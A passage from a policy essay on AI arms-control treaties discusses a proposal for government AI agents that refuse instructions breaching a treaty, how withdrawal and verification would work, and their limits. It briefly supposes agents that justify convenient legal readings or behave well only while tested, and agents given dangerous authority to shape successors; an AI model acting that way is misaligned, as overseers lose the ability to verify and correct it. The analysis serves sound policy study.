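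If switches are reliable, it makes sense to let a state leave after disarming, since the departing state gets a peaceful procedure and the others get proof that it is harmless. Without reliable switches, the rule would bind small states but not the two that matter most. A more modest rule would let a great power keep its chips but require inspectors to stay until the notice period ended. That would prevent the early breakout in the example, but not a race after the inspectors left.

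### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes another way for governments to bind themselves. Governments are likely to give more of their work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The article suggests designing these agents to follow their government's instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider how to interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach, and it would refuse if the risk was too high.

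Under an agreement to limit AI, a government's research agents would refuse to help with a training run above the ceiling. Their refusal would partly enforce the treaty, with fewer intrusive inspections. The article suggests that states could even make "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share the benefits of AI.

The article leaves open how such treaties should deal with withdrawal. Much would depend on whether the agents also followed the withdrawal clause. If they did, a government would find it harder to stop complying on the day it gave notice, because its agents would keep refusing to break the treaty until the notice period ended.

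Someone would still have to decide whether a withdrawal notice was valid. In 2003, North Korea's agents would have had to judge whether a state can revive a notice it suspended ten years earlier. According to the article, governments will probably want their agents to consider national interests when a treaty has several defensible readings, so agents working for different states might disagree about whether one of those states had left. The treaty could name a tribunal to settle these disputes.

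AI agents that kept obeying the treaty after their state had lawfully withdrawn would make the right to leave almost worthless. They could stop a reckless government from abandoning a sound agreement, but they would also keep a sensible government bound to a mistaken one. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions the danger of locking agents into a text written at one time, and suggests that a tribunal able to change its rulings would reduce this danger.

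A determined government could replace its treaty-following AI agents or give their work to people. Developers often release new models, and the article offers no settled way to make each new generation follow the treaty. It considers having existing agents build obedience to the treaty into their successors, but warns that this might require giving the existing agents a dangerous amount of access and authority. Treaty-following agents would therefore probably make leaving slower and more expensive, especially for a government that relied on them heavily, but not impossible.

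The other members would also have to check that the agents were following the treaty. They could compare each model with an approved version or require agents to connect regularly to a certified server, but a hidden data centre could run other models. The article describes present agents as too brittle and unreliable for the task. More capable agents should make fewer legal mistakes, but they may also be better at justifying a convenient interpretation, and a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. Members that reduced inspections because they trusted such agents could be slower to notice a breakout than if they had never used the agents.
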